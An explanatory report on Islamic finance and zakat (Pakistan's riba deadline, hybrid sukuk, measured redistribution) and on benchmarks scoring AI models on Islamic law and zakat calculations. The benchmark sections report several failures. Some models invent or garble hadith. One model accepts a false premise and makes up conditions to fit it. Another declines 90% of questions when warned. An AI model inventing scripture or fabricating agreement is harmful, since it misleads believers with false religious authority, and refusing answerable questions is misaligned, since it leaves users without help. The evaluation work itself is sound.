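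Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court ruled in April 2022 that the country must end riba, and the 26th Amendment to the constitution sets a deadline of 1 January 2028. *Pakistan targets interest-free financial system by 2027* (Nizami, 2026) reports that the finance ministry began work in June 2026 on a phased plan under which all new government financing will follow sharia rules. The State Bank of Pakistan has adopted 20 AAOIFI standards. Most of the system has yet to convert. Islamic banking had 23.7% of the country's banking assets and 29.2% of deposits at the end of June 2026, according to Arab News' *Pakistan issues over $7 billion in hybrid sukuk as Islamic finance expands* (2026).

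Pakistan will keep paying interest after its 2028 riba deadline because the government will honour existing debts on their original terms and replace them with Islamic financing only as they mature. Geo News' *Pakistan's trillion-rupee interest burden to persist beyond 2028 riba deadline* (2026) puts the budget for interest payments at more than 8 trillion rupees, over 70% of which goes to local banks. The government expects most domestically owned institutions to move to Islamic finance, while most foreign-owned banks may continue to offer both Islamic and conventional finance.

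The replacement is an example of what the critics object to. Since April 2026 Pakistan has issued more than 2 trillion rupees (7.2 billion dollars) of "hybrid" sukuk, which combine a lease with a murabaha so that the government does not need a building or road to back every rupee it raises. Usmani's 2007 paper questioned such mixtures because the murabaha part is a debt, and most jurists forbid trading in debts.

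### What a short account should contain

Someone who asks whether Islamic finance is really free of interest may want only a paragraph in reply. An informed one would make these points:

1. Most jurists hold that bank interest is riba, and they permit credit sales and leases at a profit. By the standards that most Islamic banks follow, murabaha, ijara and sukuk are therefore lawful if the parties observe the conditions.
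2. Many Islamic economists, and some of the jurists who write the standards, say that much of the industry's practice reproduces interest-bearing debt. The payments often are the same, and Malaysian deposit returns follow interest rates.
3. Defenders reply that the Qur'an itself separates trade from riba, and that ownership, liability and a debt that cannot grow are real differences.
4. The criticism is stronger for some products than for others. It is strongest for organised tawarruq, which the International Islamic Fiqh Academy prohibited in 2009, and for sukuk with a guaranteed repurchase price. It is much weaker for a lease in which the bank bears the risks of an owner, and it hardly applies to genuine profit-and-loss sharing.
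5. The critics want different things. Some want Islamic banks to be stricter, and others doubt that all bank interest is riba.

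## Zakat as redistribution: the argument and the measured effects

Nobody disputes that zakat transfers money, whereas critics of Islamic banking question whether a tawarruq is really a sale. Economists disagree about how much zakat transfers, who bears the cost, and whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor.

### The case for zakat

In *Fiqh al Zakah*, a comparative study of zakat rules, the Egyptian-born jurist Yusuf al Qaradawi calls zakat the "socio-financial" pillar of Islam. He places it within the financial system of Muslim society, whereas jurists usually discuss it next to prayer, as an act of worship. Monzer Kahf's *The Social Aspects of Islamic Economics* groups it with voluntary gifts and endowments. *Zakah Economic and Social Effects*, from Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, ranks zakat above the inheritance rules and the ban on usury as a means of narrowing economic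 gaps.

The argument that zakat redistributes wealth starts from its rules. Zakat falls on wealth, so it reaches a rich person who earns little this year. The nisab exempts people with small holdings, and most of the eight permitted categories of recipient are people in need. Zakat also gives people a reason to invest idle money, since 100,000 dollars kept in a safe falls to about 77,600 after ten years of paying 2.5% a year.

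Other claims concern the whole economy. *The Institution of Zakat and Its Economic Impact on Society* (2019) argues that zakat increases the money supply and therefore demand, relieves debtors, and could build up a reserve in good years for a depression. The money supply claim is doubtful because a transfer creates no new money. A better argument is that zakat raises demand because poor recipients spend more of each extra dollar than rich payers would have.

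Kuran (1989) reports in *On the Notion of Economic Justice in Contemporary Islamic Thought* that Islamic economists accept moderate inequality and rule out only the extreme kind, in which some people live in luxury while others barely survive. He found that all of them regarded zakat as a very powerful instrument for preventing such extremes.

### What a 2.5% levy moves

Suppose the nisab is $10,000 and a village has twelve households. One owns a factory, one rents its home and has savings, and ten are poor. The poor households share all the zakat equally.

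| Household | Total wealth | Zakat if home and factory are exempt | Zakat if only the home is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory owner (home 500,000, factory 1,400,000, cash and goods 100,000) | 2,000,000 | 2,500 | 37,500 |
| Saver (cash 200,000) | 200,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Each poor household (cash 2,000) | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Each poor household receives** | | **750** | **4,250** |

Under the usual rules, the saver pays twice as much zakat as a factory owner who is ten times richer. The saver pays 2.5% of total wealth and the factory owner pays 0.125%. If the saver buys a home for 150,000 dollars, their zakat drops from 5,000 dollars to 1,250, although the household is no poorer.

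The 750 dollars raise a poor household's wealth by more than a third, which matters a great deal to that household, but the factory owner's share of the village's wealth only falls from 90.1% to 90.0%. Zakat can therefore relieve poverty while leaving inequality almost unchanged. If the factory also counted as wealth subject to zakat, each poor household's wealth would more than triple and the owner's share would fall to 88.4%. Even then, an owner whose assets return 5% a year would earn 100,000 dollars, pay 37,500 in zakat and end the year richer.

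### Kuran's objection

Timur Kuran, the critic of Islamic economics from the previous section, made the exemption of factories from zakat central to his case in *The Economic System in Contemporary Islamic Thought* (1986). The traditional zakat base suited seventh-century Arabia, where wealth consisted largely of animals, crops and precious metals, but modern economies produce most of their income in manufacturing, transport and services. Kuran complained that Islamic economists detailed the zakat on camels (one goat for every five, up to twenty-four camels) but suggested no rate for cars. He predicted that most of the burden would fall on poor peasants and almost none on "shipping tycoons, industrial bosses, and bureaucrats". Since most poor households work in farming and most rich ones do not, he thought zakat might even increase inequality.

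He added that the fixed weights produce arbitrary results. In 1984 the gold nisab was worth about $1,100 and the silver nisab about $200, so two equally wealthy people could owe different amounts. He also pointed out that every modern state already redistributes through taxes and benefits, so zakat has to do better than those.

Kuran's description of the zakat base is too narrow, because the rules most jurists apply today also cover cash and goods for sale. A shipping tycoon would therefore owe zakat on money in the bank, though not on the ships.

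The Malaysian evidence supports him on who pays. Malaysia collected zakat from rice-growing households, 88% of which were below the poverty line, and exempted most property owners and wage earners. Ngah (1979), in *Distribution of the Zakat Burden on Padi Producers in Malaysia*, used data from four parts of the country and estimated the levy at 8.3% of the growers' gross income. It took a larger share of their net income, after they had paid for seed, labour and any rent: 16% for farmers who owned their land and 20% for tenants.

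The levy on gross output widened inequality among the growers. In Ngah's calculation, the same levy on net income reduced it. So the harm came from how officials defined the tax base, and a reform within agriculture could have removed it. The study is old and covers one crop, and cannot show how a general levy on savings would work.

### Proposals to widen the base

Reformers accept much of this criticism and want zakat to cover modern wealth. Participants at a 1962 meeting in Damascus favoured a levy of 10% on industrial machinery. Mohammad Abdul Mannan, an Islamic economist, supported the principle but thought that rate would slow industrial growth. He cited the precedent of the caliph Umar, who imposed zakat on horses after people began to trade them in large numbers, although the Prophet had exempted them. Another reformer argued that the Qur'an is vague about zakat's sources and rates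 because it leaves them to the judgement of each Muslim community. Al Qaradawi devotes separate chapters to income-earning assets and to the earnings of workers and professionals.

The opposing view is that the sources and rates come from the Prophet and nobody may change them. Kuran notes that some writers held both positions. Abdin Ahmad Salama of Riyadh University wrote that no authority on earth may alter the rates, but also wanted zakat to cover all earned income. F. R. Faridi of King Abdulaziz University proposed keeping traditional zakat and adding a separate tax system to correct its effects. In Kuran's illustration of the plan, zakat moves 300 dollars from A to B, and the state then taxes B 200 dollars and gives the money to A, so B keeps only 100 dollars even though the state has applied zakat in full.

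From the 1950s onwards, rulings by Saudi Arabia's Grand Mufti widened the zakat base to include some profits and dividends, as well as machines, houses and hotels. The authorities later exempted assets that the owner did not intend to sell, so owners again owed nothing on hotels or factories they meant to keep. In the fiscal year 1973–74 zakat raised 0.01% of gross national product, partly because people hid their assets or used loopholes, although Mannan had expected little evasion of a religious duty.

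The extensions would have different effects. A levy on salaries raises a lot of money, but a worker who earns 20,000 dollars and spends it all would pay 500. Under the traditional rules, which charge only what is left after a year, the same worker would owe nothing on that income. Zakat on salaries therefore works like a flat income tax and falls largely on people in the middle. Company assets and shares belong mostly to the rich, so including them does more to reduce inequality. The amount due on shares depends heavily on the method. An investor with 100,000 dollars in a company pays 2,500 if the full market value counts, but 750 if exempt buildings and machines are left out and make up 70% of the company's value.

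In 1989 Kuran conceded that a broad zakat could reduce inequality, but said nobody had demonstrated it. He also warned that a scheme designed around existing industries would weaken as new kinds of income appeared.

### How much people pay

Nobody knows how much zakat Muslims pay in total. *Between God, the People, and the State* (Gallien, Javed and van den Boogaard, 2023) cites estimates from 200 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. National figures are better but still need careful interpretation.

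Indonesia's zakat agency, BAZNAS, publishes official accounts for itself and hundreds of other collecting organisations. Its *Laporan Pengelolaan Zakat Nasional Akhir Tahun 2025* (2026) gives total collections for 2025 as 44.7 trillion rupiah, 9.5% more than in 2024. The head of the agency puts potential collections at 327 trillion rupiah, or about 19.2 billion dollars, according to ANTARA News' *Baznas, Bappenas integrate zakat into national development planning*. On that estimate, Indonesia collected about 14% of the potential.

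That comparison overstates the share of potential zakat collected, because the 44.7 trillion also includes voluntary gifts, animals for sacrifice and other religious funds. The organisations' own accounts show only 4.3 trillion rupiah of ordinary zakat, slightly less than the year before, and 0.7 trillion of zakat al-fitr, a small payment due at the end of Ramadan. Together these are 1.5% of the potential. Another 32.8 trillion is "off balance sheet", meaning it did not pass through those accounts, and BAZNAS does not divide it into zakat and other giving. Even if all of it were zakat, the total would be under 12% of the potential. BAZNAS also reports identical off-balance-sheet figures for money collected and money spent.

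The potential is also an uncertain estimate of what zakat would raise if everyone paid what they owed, and it grows with every asset or income the estimator includes. A low percentage also does not prove that Indonesians neglect zakat, because many may give it directly to neighbours without it being recorded.

Pakistan shows how large that unrecorded giving can be. *Zakat Payments in Pakistan Exceed State Social Protection* (Gallien, Javed and van den Boogaard, 2025) uses a nationally representative 2024 telephone survey of 7,500 Sunni Muslims. From this survey, the International Centre for Tax and Development, which runs the project with the Lahore University of Management Sciences, estimates that Sunnis in Pakistan pay over 619 billion rupees (1.7 billion pounds) a year in zakat. The country's largest state cash-transfer programme had a budget of about 599 billion rupees for 2024–25. Survey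 respondents may exaggerate their giving, but the researchers consider their estimate conservative.

### Compulsory and voluntary payment

Making zakat compulsory does not guarantee that most of it reaches the state. Pakistan has had compulsory collection since the 1980s and deducts zakat from bank accounts, but the state fund receives only about 2% of the total that ICTD estimates. Three quarters of givers in the survey paid individuals directly, and fewer than 2% used the state fund.

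In an earlier survey, Gallien and colleagues compared three zakat systems by questioning 5,484 people in Pakistan, Egypt and Morocco in 2020. Egypt had a state-run fund with voluntary payment, and the Moroccan state had no role. Fewer than 5% of respondents in Pakistan and fewer than 15% in Egypt said they had contributed to the state fund. In all three countries, most respondents regarded zakat as a duty enforced by social pressure and by God, not by the government. The researchers attribute the weakness of the state funds partly to low trust in the state.

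The three countries differ in too many ways for the surveys to show that compulsion itself drives people away. But the surveys are evidence against the idea that a law is enough to bring zakat into public budgets. Private giving also has a drawback, since no one checks whether the money reaches the poorest, and a family that knows no rich people may get nothing.

The evidence from Pakistan on this point is fairly encouraging. In a January 2026 working paper, Gallien, Javed and van den Boogaard combined the survey of 7,500 people with records on more than 118,000 recipients of the state fund in Punjab. They also ran experiments in which respondents chose between hypothetical recipients with different characteristics. Most zakat went to women, who are poorer and have less access to state help, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence of ethnic bias. According to ICTD, respondents were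 most likely to choose widows. These results concern who receives zakat, and the researchers note that little is known about its effect on the distribution of income.

### Effects on poverty and inequality

Studies of poverty usually report the headcount, which is the share of people below the poverty line, and the poverty gap, which is how far below it they are. If the line is 100 dollars a month and a household lives on 60, a payment of 30 cuts its gap from 40 dollars to 10 but leaves the headcount unchanged. Measuring inequality requires data on the rich as well. The usual measure, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

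The most thorough evaluation of a state scheme among these studies is Khan's (2007) doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Did zakat deliver welfare and justice*, which analysed Pakistan's household income and expenditure surveys from 1985 to 1994. The lowest income groups bore the heaviest burden. Payments to recipients were worth less than 30% of the poverty line, so they could not lift a household without other income out of poverty. Some of the money also went to better-off households. Zakat slightly reduced both the poverty headcount and the poverty gap, and marginally reduced inequality. Khan concludes that most of the time the scheme seems to have taken money from the poor and given it back to the poor. He blames the government of General Zia, which used zakat to win political support, so the findings apply to one badly run scheme and not to zakat in general.

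A study from Indonesia is more favourable. *Zakat for poverty alleviation and income inequality reduction* examined 1,309 people who received help from BAZNAS in five cities and regencies of West Java, and found that the programmes significantly reduced poverty and income inequality among them. But a Gini coefficient for recipients alone leaves out everyone who paid. It can fall because the poorest recipients catch up with the others, even if the gap between them and the rich stays the same. Regular visits from BAZNAS staff also helped to raise household incomes, so the money may not explain all of the improvement.

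The way organisations spend zakat also suggests that it serves as relief. Of the 2025 spending that BAZNAS breaks down by recipient, 88% went to the poor and needy. Nearly half of programme spending was humanitarian aid, and under 8% went to economic programmes. Spending averaged about 220,000 rupiah (13 dollars) for each of the 43.7 million recipients. That can pay for food for a while, but it will hardly change a family's place in the distribution of wealth.

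### What a short explanation may claim

A careful answer can describe zakat as a compulsory religious transfer from people above a wealth threshold to named groups, most of them in need. It can add that the sums are large and that zakat relieves some poverty. It should present reduced inequality as the proponents' aim, because studies have found small effects or none, and the Malaysian levy on rice made inequality worse. If there is room, it should also explain that the effect depends on which assets count, since a zakat that exempts factories takes little from their owners.

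## Tests of knowledge against a fixed answer key

A model has to get the rules right before it can explain murabaha or zakat fairly. Researchers mostly test this with an answer key, the set of answers that a test counts as correct. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test of this kind for Islamic finance. The team, most of whom work at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released the test in April 2026.

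### The questions in SAHM

SAHM contains 14,380 items in Arabic, including accounting exams and reports on companies. Two parts concern Islamic law, one with 811 questions from AAOIFI's sharia standards and the other with 2,000 from online fatwa archives.

For the first part, the team ran text-recognition software on the 1,264-page Arabic edition of the standards, and two experts in Islamic finance corrected the result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted questions and answers, with instructions to keep every condition and add nothing from outside the text, and experts revised the drafts. The answer key therefore closely follows one standard-setter and will go out of date when the standards change. For example, if AAOIFI adopts its draft Standard 62, some answers about sukuk may become wrong. Many of the questions are also unlike those a bank customer would ask. In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*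 (2026), a later experiment that reused the 811 questions, two experts excluded 340 as non-advisory.

For the second part, the team collected about 20,000 fatwas from 13 websites and kept 11,953 on financial subjects. They held back 2,000 for the test and left the rest for training models. The paper reports sources from seven Arab countries, but the websites it lists come from only five: Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan, Qatar and Syria. Eight of the 13 sites are Saudi, and none is Malaysian or Pakistani. Where Malaysian and Gulf scholars disagree, as on bay al-ina, the answer key presumably follows the Gulf scholars. The editors also removed the name of the scholar whom a questioner was addressing, so a model often cannot tell whose opinion the key contains.

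Of the 2,000 test questions, 792 are about zakat, 407 about riba, 234 about murabaha and 102 about ijara, but only six are about sukuk. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model knows common rulings on zakat and riba, but almost no evidence of what it knows about sukuk.

The test also consists mostly of settled law. Elbadry and colleagues found that 74% of the fatwa questions concern rulings on which the schools of law agree, such as the prohibition of riba. On 289 questions, about 14%, recognised schools differ materially, for example on whether something is permitted. Zakat accounts for 173 of these, mainly because the schools calculate it differently. The team counted only disagreements between schools, not the economists' dispute over form and substance. For a disputed question, the reference answer lists the valid alternatives and a written answer may give any of them, but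 the multiple-choice version has only one correct letter.

Every SAHM question on Islamic law includes an instruction to answer by sharia rulings or Islamic finance standards. SAHM therefore measures whether a model knows the Islamic rule when asked for it, not whether it would apply the rule without being asked.

### How the answers are scored

The 2,000 fatwa questions exist in two versions. For the multiple-choice version, Gemini 2.5 Pro added three wrong options to each question, based on common misconceptions. Arabic speakers checked the result. After a final audit, the team discarded the 5% of questions that did not match the original fatwa.

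In the other version, the model writes its own answer, as it does for the 811 questions on standards. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer against the reference from 0 to 10, with up to four points for the ruling, two for its conditions and exceptions, two for accuracy, one for clear Arabic and one for directness.

Elbadry and colleagues say that they score the ruling and not the evidence behind it, so a model loses no points for citing a different but valid verse. They don't fully separate the two, because for fatwas they instruct the judge to give a minimal answer without the essential justification only 0 or 1 of the four points for the ruling.

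An answer can also get a good grade despite a serious omission. Suppose that, under the reference answer, a murabaha is lawful only if the bank owns the car before reselling it. An answer that calls murabaha lawful but omits this condition would lose two points and could still score 8 out of 10, even though the ruling depends on the condition.

Two Arabic-speaking experts graded a sample of 200 written answers with the same instructions. Their average grades correlated with the judge's at 0.92, and the typical difference was about 0.6 points. This agreement is close enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but not models whose averages differ by a tenth of a point.

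### Results

Elbadry and colleagues report results for 20 models, although they give the number as 19 in the abstract they published with the conference version in July 2026. The table shows 11 of them. Fanar, ALLaM, Jais and SILMA are small models built for Arabic. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Fatwas, multiple choice (%) | Fatwas, written (0–10) | Fatwas, written, with GPT-4o as judge | Standards, written (0–10) |
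|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.75 | 8.81 | 9.18 | 8.04 |
| GPT-5 | 90.75 | 8.05 | – | 8.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.90 | 9.16 | 9.32 | 9.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.15 | 7.60 | 8.86 | 8.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.70 | 6.52 | 8.04 | 6.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.90 | 6.53 | – | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.90 | 4.76 | 2.24 | 3.72 |
| Fanar 9B | 74.45 | 4.46 | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| ALLaM 7B | 74.40 | 4.22 | 4.49 | 4.94 |
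| Jais 2 8B | 66.10 | 2.51 | – | 4.25 |
| SILMA 9B | 62.55 | 2.07 | 1.61 | 3.35 |

The best models answer most questions about these rulings correctly. On multiple choice, the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 differed by 20 questions out of 2,000, or 1 percentage point. The gap shrank to 0.4 points when the team repeated the test with each model's recommended settings.

The Arabic models did much worse, but their small size may matter more than their language. Qwen 2.5 7B, a similarly small general-purpose model, scored 70.00%, in the middle of the Arabic models' range.

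All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. MBZUAI's public leaderboard repeats the paper's scores and lists no newer model. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a question-answering system that looks up Islamic sources. It uses the same 2,000 fatwa questions but compares the system with models of the same generation, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Companies have since released considerably stronger models, so current models would probably score higher.

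Gemini 3 Flash got the highest grades for written answers from a judge model made by the same company, on questions that another Gemini model had helped to write. Elbadry and colleagues checked for favouritism by grading the answers again with GPT-4o, and Gemini's grades rose. They argue that if the first judge had inflated those grades, a neutral judge should have lowered them. But GPT-4o gave higher grades to most models. Gemini 3 Flash came first with both judges, but on the AAOIFI questions its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.12 points with the Gemini judge and only 0.23 with GPT-4o. The narrower lead could mean that the first judge was biased, or that grades bunch together near the maximum of 10.

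### A mix-up in the written grades

Two of the paper's tables give different grades for ALLaM and SILMA. The main table gives ALLaM 4.94 for standards and 4.22 for fatwas, while a table about further training reverses the two grades. The main table is very probably right, because it matches a third table that lists the grades from both judges.

The correction changes one finding. Elbadry and colleagues trained ALLaM further on SAHM's own training data, which includes 9,953 fatwas. The mislabelled table shows its fatwa grade rising from 4.94 to 6.48, but those grades are for the questions on standards. ALLaM's fatwa results barely changed, with its written grade going from 4.22 to 4.12 and its multiple-choice score from 74.40% to 74.45%. The training can still help a small model, as Jais, whose grades are the same in both tables, improved on written fatwas from 2.51 to 4.69.

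### Recognising a ruling and writing one

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising a correct ruling than at writing one. They point out that Claude Opus 4.5 chose the right option 91.75% of the time but scored 8.81 out of 10 for its written fatwas, and that GPT-5 scored 90.75% and 8.05.

The two kinds of score are not comparable because the percentage is the share of right answers, while the grade averages partial credit, including points for clarity and directness. A model could state every ruling correctly and still average 8.8 because it left out some conditions.

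Lucky guesses also raise the percentage. Suppose a model knows 89% of the answers and picks at random among the four options for the other 11%. Its expected score is:

0.89 + 0.11 × 0.25 = 0.9175

That equals Claude Opus 4.5's score, so its results are consistent with no gap. The same correction lowers GPT-5's score to 87.7%, well above its written grade of 8.05, and Gemini 3 Flash's to 86.5%, below its written grade of 9.16. For the best models, the gap is small, absent or reversed.

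The claim is better supported for weaker models. ALLaM's multiple-choice score is still 65.9% after the correction for guessing, but both judges scored its written fatwas below 4.5. Comparing two models with the same multiple-choice score avoids the problem of units. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 84.90% on the multiple-choice fatwas, but on written fatwas Llama got 4.76 and Haiku 6.53. The difference was larger on standards, where Llama got 3.72 and Haiku 7.00. Models with equal multiple-choice scores can therefore differ greatly when they write answers, which is what users normally ask for.

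Even this does not prove that Llama has learned a ruling but fails to produce it, because poor Arabic or a missing justification can also lower a grade. Both versions use the same 2,000 questions, so researchers could count how often a model picks the right option and then writes a ruling that contradicts it. The judge already flags contradictions with the reference, so most of the data should exist.

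The paper also treats long answers as a sign of uncertainty. The human fatwas are most often about 50 words long, while the models' answers are most often about 300. But the editors had trimmed the human fatwas, and the models may have written more because the prompt asked for a detailed answer, with evidence where possible.

### Errors and invented scripture

Two annotators classified 500 wrong answers from the whole test. Misunderstood concepts and wrong rulings together made up 58.5% of the errors, and wrong rulings alone made up 25.2%. The sample includes accounting and business questions, so not all of these are mistakes about Islamic law. For example, one misunderstood concept was from conventional accounting. Qwen 2.5 72B confused the total interest on a construction loan with the part that a company may add to the cost of the building.

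Invented evidence was the next most common problem, making up 11.4% of errors according to the main text and 12.1% according to the appendix. In one case, Gemma 3 27B labeled a permissible transaction forbidden and cited a garbled version of an authentic hadith (a report of something the Prophet said or did). Misquoted hadith made up another 2.0% of errors.

*Ansari* (2026), written by the developers of an Islamic chatbot, says that a model which invents a hadith "does not merely err; it manufactures religious authority." An invented hadith is worse than an ordinary mistake because jurists derive rulings from hadith, and a believer may accept a hadith without asking for further reasons.

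The percentages above are shares of wrong answers, not of all answers. If a model got 10% of its answers wrong and 12% of those contained invented evidence, that would be about 1.2% of all its answers. The real figure could be higher, because the annotators looked only at wrong answers and would have missed any correct ruling supported by an invented hadith. Elbadry and colleagues leave checking citations to future work. Their prompt asked for evidence, which may have encouraged models to invent it.

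*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers about the Qur'an, hadith and Islamic law, found that apparently invented references were rare. The common fault was vague references, such as "The Prophet said" with no collection or number. The two results are compatible, since one describes a set of answers and the other a sample of errors, partly from small, weak models. Vague references are less harmful than false ones, but readers cannot check them either.

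Elbadry and colleagues also found that models got more rulings right when the reference fatwa cited more scripture. Accuracy rose from about 28% for fatwas that cited no verse or hadith to about 55% for those that cited six or more. They suggest that the texts may help a model find the ruling, or that such questions are easier or more common in training data. If the second explanation is right, models may be weakest on modern products, for which there is little scripture to quote.

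### Translated questions and schools of law

SAHM uses only Arabic, but many people ask about Islamic finance in other languages. *ShariaBench* (Togmanov, 2026), a master's thesis at MBZUAI, tested models in six languages on subjects that include Islamic banking, zakat and capital markets. Half of the test consists of calculations, and the other half is multiple choice and compares translated questions with ones that people wrote directly in the test language.

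The ranking of the models reversed between translated and native questions. Open-source models did relatively well on the translated questions but fell behind on the native ones. A developer who tested models only on translated questions could therefore choose the wrong one for users in Indonesia or Turkey. The native questions were also harder, especially long ones in languages with complicated word forms.

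Togmanov also found that models were overconfident on translated questions and underconfident on native ones. A model is overconfident if, for example, it is 90% sure of answers that are right only 75% of the time. The models' confidence must therefore have fallen by more than their accuracy between the translated and native questions. Togmanov concludes that confidence depends on how familiar the wording is rather than on real knowledge. That is plausible, but native questions may also cover local products and rules that the translated ones lack, which could explain some of the difference.

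An earlier test, FiqhQA, had a similar result. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) took 120 questions from an Arabic encyclopedia of Islamic law and translated them into English. Models had to give the ruling of each of the four Sunni schools. The questions cover zakat but not commercial law. GPT-4o, the best of six models, gave fully correct answers 46% of the time in English and 28% in the original Arabic. In English it did best on the Hanafi school (56%) and worst on the Maliki school (37%). Atif and colleagues suspect that Hanafi material is more common online.

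The correct answer to a question about zakat can depend on the school of law. For example, a model that gives a Hanafi the majority view on gold jewellery has answered incorrectly.

In another test, Atif and colleagues warned the models about the harm of a wrong answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if in any doubt. With the milder of two warnings, GPT-4o still answered every question in English and got about 45% wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash got nearly all of its Arabic answers right, but it declined to answer 90% of the questions, which made it of little use. The test had only 48 questions in each language.

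Atif and colleagues think a good system should respond to financial questions that lack details by asking for them, instead of just declining to answer. For example, someone who asks whether a car loan is permitted may mean a bank loan or a murabaha, and the model could find out which with one question.

FiqhQA's scoring could discourage some useful answers. In the "I don't know" experiment, Atif and colleagues prompted models to leave out unnecessary information and to mention disagreement only within the school in question. They acknowledge that an answer with relevant extra information may count as only partly correct.

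### Commercial law in broader tests

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to finance. An expert in Islamic law took material from 38 legal texts of seven Sunni and Shi'i schools, and the team turned it into 718 questions. Some are about commercial contracts, including salam (payment now for goods delivered later), istisna (an order to manufacture something), mudaraba, and the exchange of gold and silver.

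GPT-5 scored highest of nine models, with 67.65% correct, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65.63%. These figures are plain averages over 13 tasks, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. A single answer in the five-question task moves a model's total by about 1.5 percentage points, so the two-point gap between the top two models is weak evidence that GPT-5 is better.

The 21.25% hallucination rate that Elmahjub and colleagues report for GPT-5 includes every incorrect answer, as well as partly correct answers that contain something invented. Much of the figure therefore consists of ordinary mistakes, and it cannot be compared with SAHM's 11 or 12%.

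Models did badly at listing exact conditions, such as those that Abu Hanifa set for a valid salam. GPT-5 got 47% of these questions right after seeing worked examples, and the best result for any model was 56%. In one trick question, the researchers stated that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions, although the source gives six. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the number and made up conditions to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of such false statements, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 86%. Only six of the 51 trick questions were about legal conditions, and the others misstated the author, school or date of a book.

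Models did better on broad principles. GPT-5 got 71% on questions that connect a ruling to a legal maxim, though there are only 17 of these. One is why the Ottoman civil code judged a sale in which the seller may later buy the goods back by the parties' intent and not the form of their contract. That is close to the principle behind much criticism of tawarruq, so at least some models can explain the idea when a question leads them to it.

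This pattern is a problem for anyone who uses a model to check a contract, because the conditions decide whether a murabaha or a salam is valid. The leading models also rarely declined to answer (fewer than 4% of questions), so users got little warning. But the test is harsher than ordinary use, because some questions require the conditions on a particular page of an old legal manual, while a bank customer needs the ones that banks follow today.

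The largest general test, *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), has the least to do with finance. It tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, hadith and Islamic law. Average scores ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the law part, 34% of the questions are about prayer and 3% are about zakat. Commercial law is not among the listed topics, so a high score is not evidence that a model understands ijara or sukuk.

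The legal part of *IslamicMMLU* shows how much a score depends on the wrong options. Claude Opus 4.5 got 72.7% there and 91.75% on SAHM's fatwas, although both tests are in Arabic and have four options per question. SAHM's wrong options are common misconceptions, whereas many of those in *IslamicMMLU* are correct rulings of a different school, so a model has to match each view to its school.

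## Tests of zakat and contract calculations

A model can give the correct zakat rate, 2.5%, and still apply it to the wrong sum. The knowledge tests seldom detect this error because most of their questions are about rulings, not amounts. *Can LLMs Compute Zakat?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests the calculations.

### A benchmark made of templates

The benchmark has 129 templates, which are word problems with blanks for the numbers. Experts checked the templates, which follow AAOIFI's rules. A program fills each template with about 50 sets of values, which gives 6,450 questions in English. Versions in Arabic, Indonesian, Urdu, Hindi and Kazakh bring the total to 38,700. The program also calculates every answer, so researchers can produce questions that are not in any model's training data.

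Fifty of the templates are about zakat and 31 about Islamic inheritance. The rest cover sukuk and related pricing (21), ijara (16), istisna (9) and murabaha (2). Islamic banks use murabaha more than any other contract, but it makes up under 2% of the test, so the overall scores give almost no evidence of how well models handle it.

The results are given as FAC. The abbreviation comes from an earlier benchmark for conventional finance, which also pairs templates with programs that compute the answers. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FinChain*, define FAC as "final answer correctness", and the zakat benchmark very probably uses the same definition. If the correct answer is the number *a* and the model's answer is *b*, the model's answer counts as correct when:

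|b − a| / |a| ≤ 0.05

The model's number therefore counts as correct if it is within 5% of the right answer. Non-numeric answers, such as yes or no, must match exactly.

### From question to mark

Here is an invented question of the same kind. Amina has 12,000 dollars in savings and owes 2,000. Her wealth has been above the nisab since 1 January 2025, and gold costs 100 dollars a gram. Using the gold nisab and the lunar year, how much zakat does she owe on 25 December 2025?

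The program would calculate the answer in four steps:

1. The nisab is 85 × 100 = 8,500 dollars.
2. Amina's net wealth is 12,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 dollars, which is above the nisab.
3. She has held it for 358 days, which is longer than a lunar year of 354 days.
4. She owes 0.025 × 10,000 = 250 dollars.

With the 5% tolerance, the program accepts anything from 237.50 to 262.50 dollars. The table shows how it would mark some likely mistakes.

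| What the model does | Answer (dollars) | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly | 250 | Correct |
| Waits for a full solar year | 0 | Wrong |
| Ignores the debt | 300 | Wrong |
| Charges only the wealth above the nisab | 37.50 | Wrong |
| Uses the solar-year rate of 2.58% | 258 | Correct |

For someone with less money, the choice between the gold and silver nisab can decide whether they owe zakat. If Amina had 8,000 dollars in savings, her net wealth would be 6,000 dollars and she would owe nothing under the gold nisab. With silver at one dollar a gram, the silver nisab would be 595 dollars and she would owe 150 dollars. A template has to name the metal, or the question has two right answers. The program also needs a special rule for people who owe nothing, because the formula above would divide by zero.

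*Can LLMs Compute Zakat?* lists the most common errors as confusing the Islamic and Gregorian calendars, misunderstanding the nisab, and giving heirs the wrong shares. The last row of the table suggests that some calendar errors could go uncounted.

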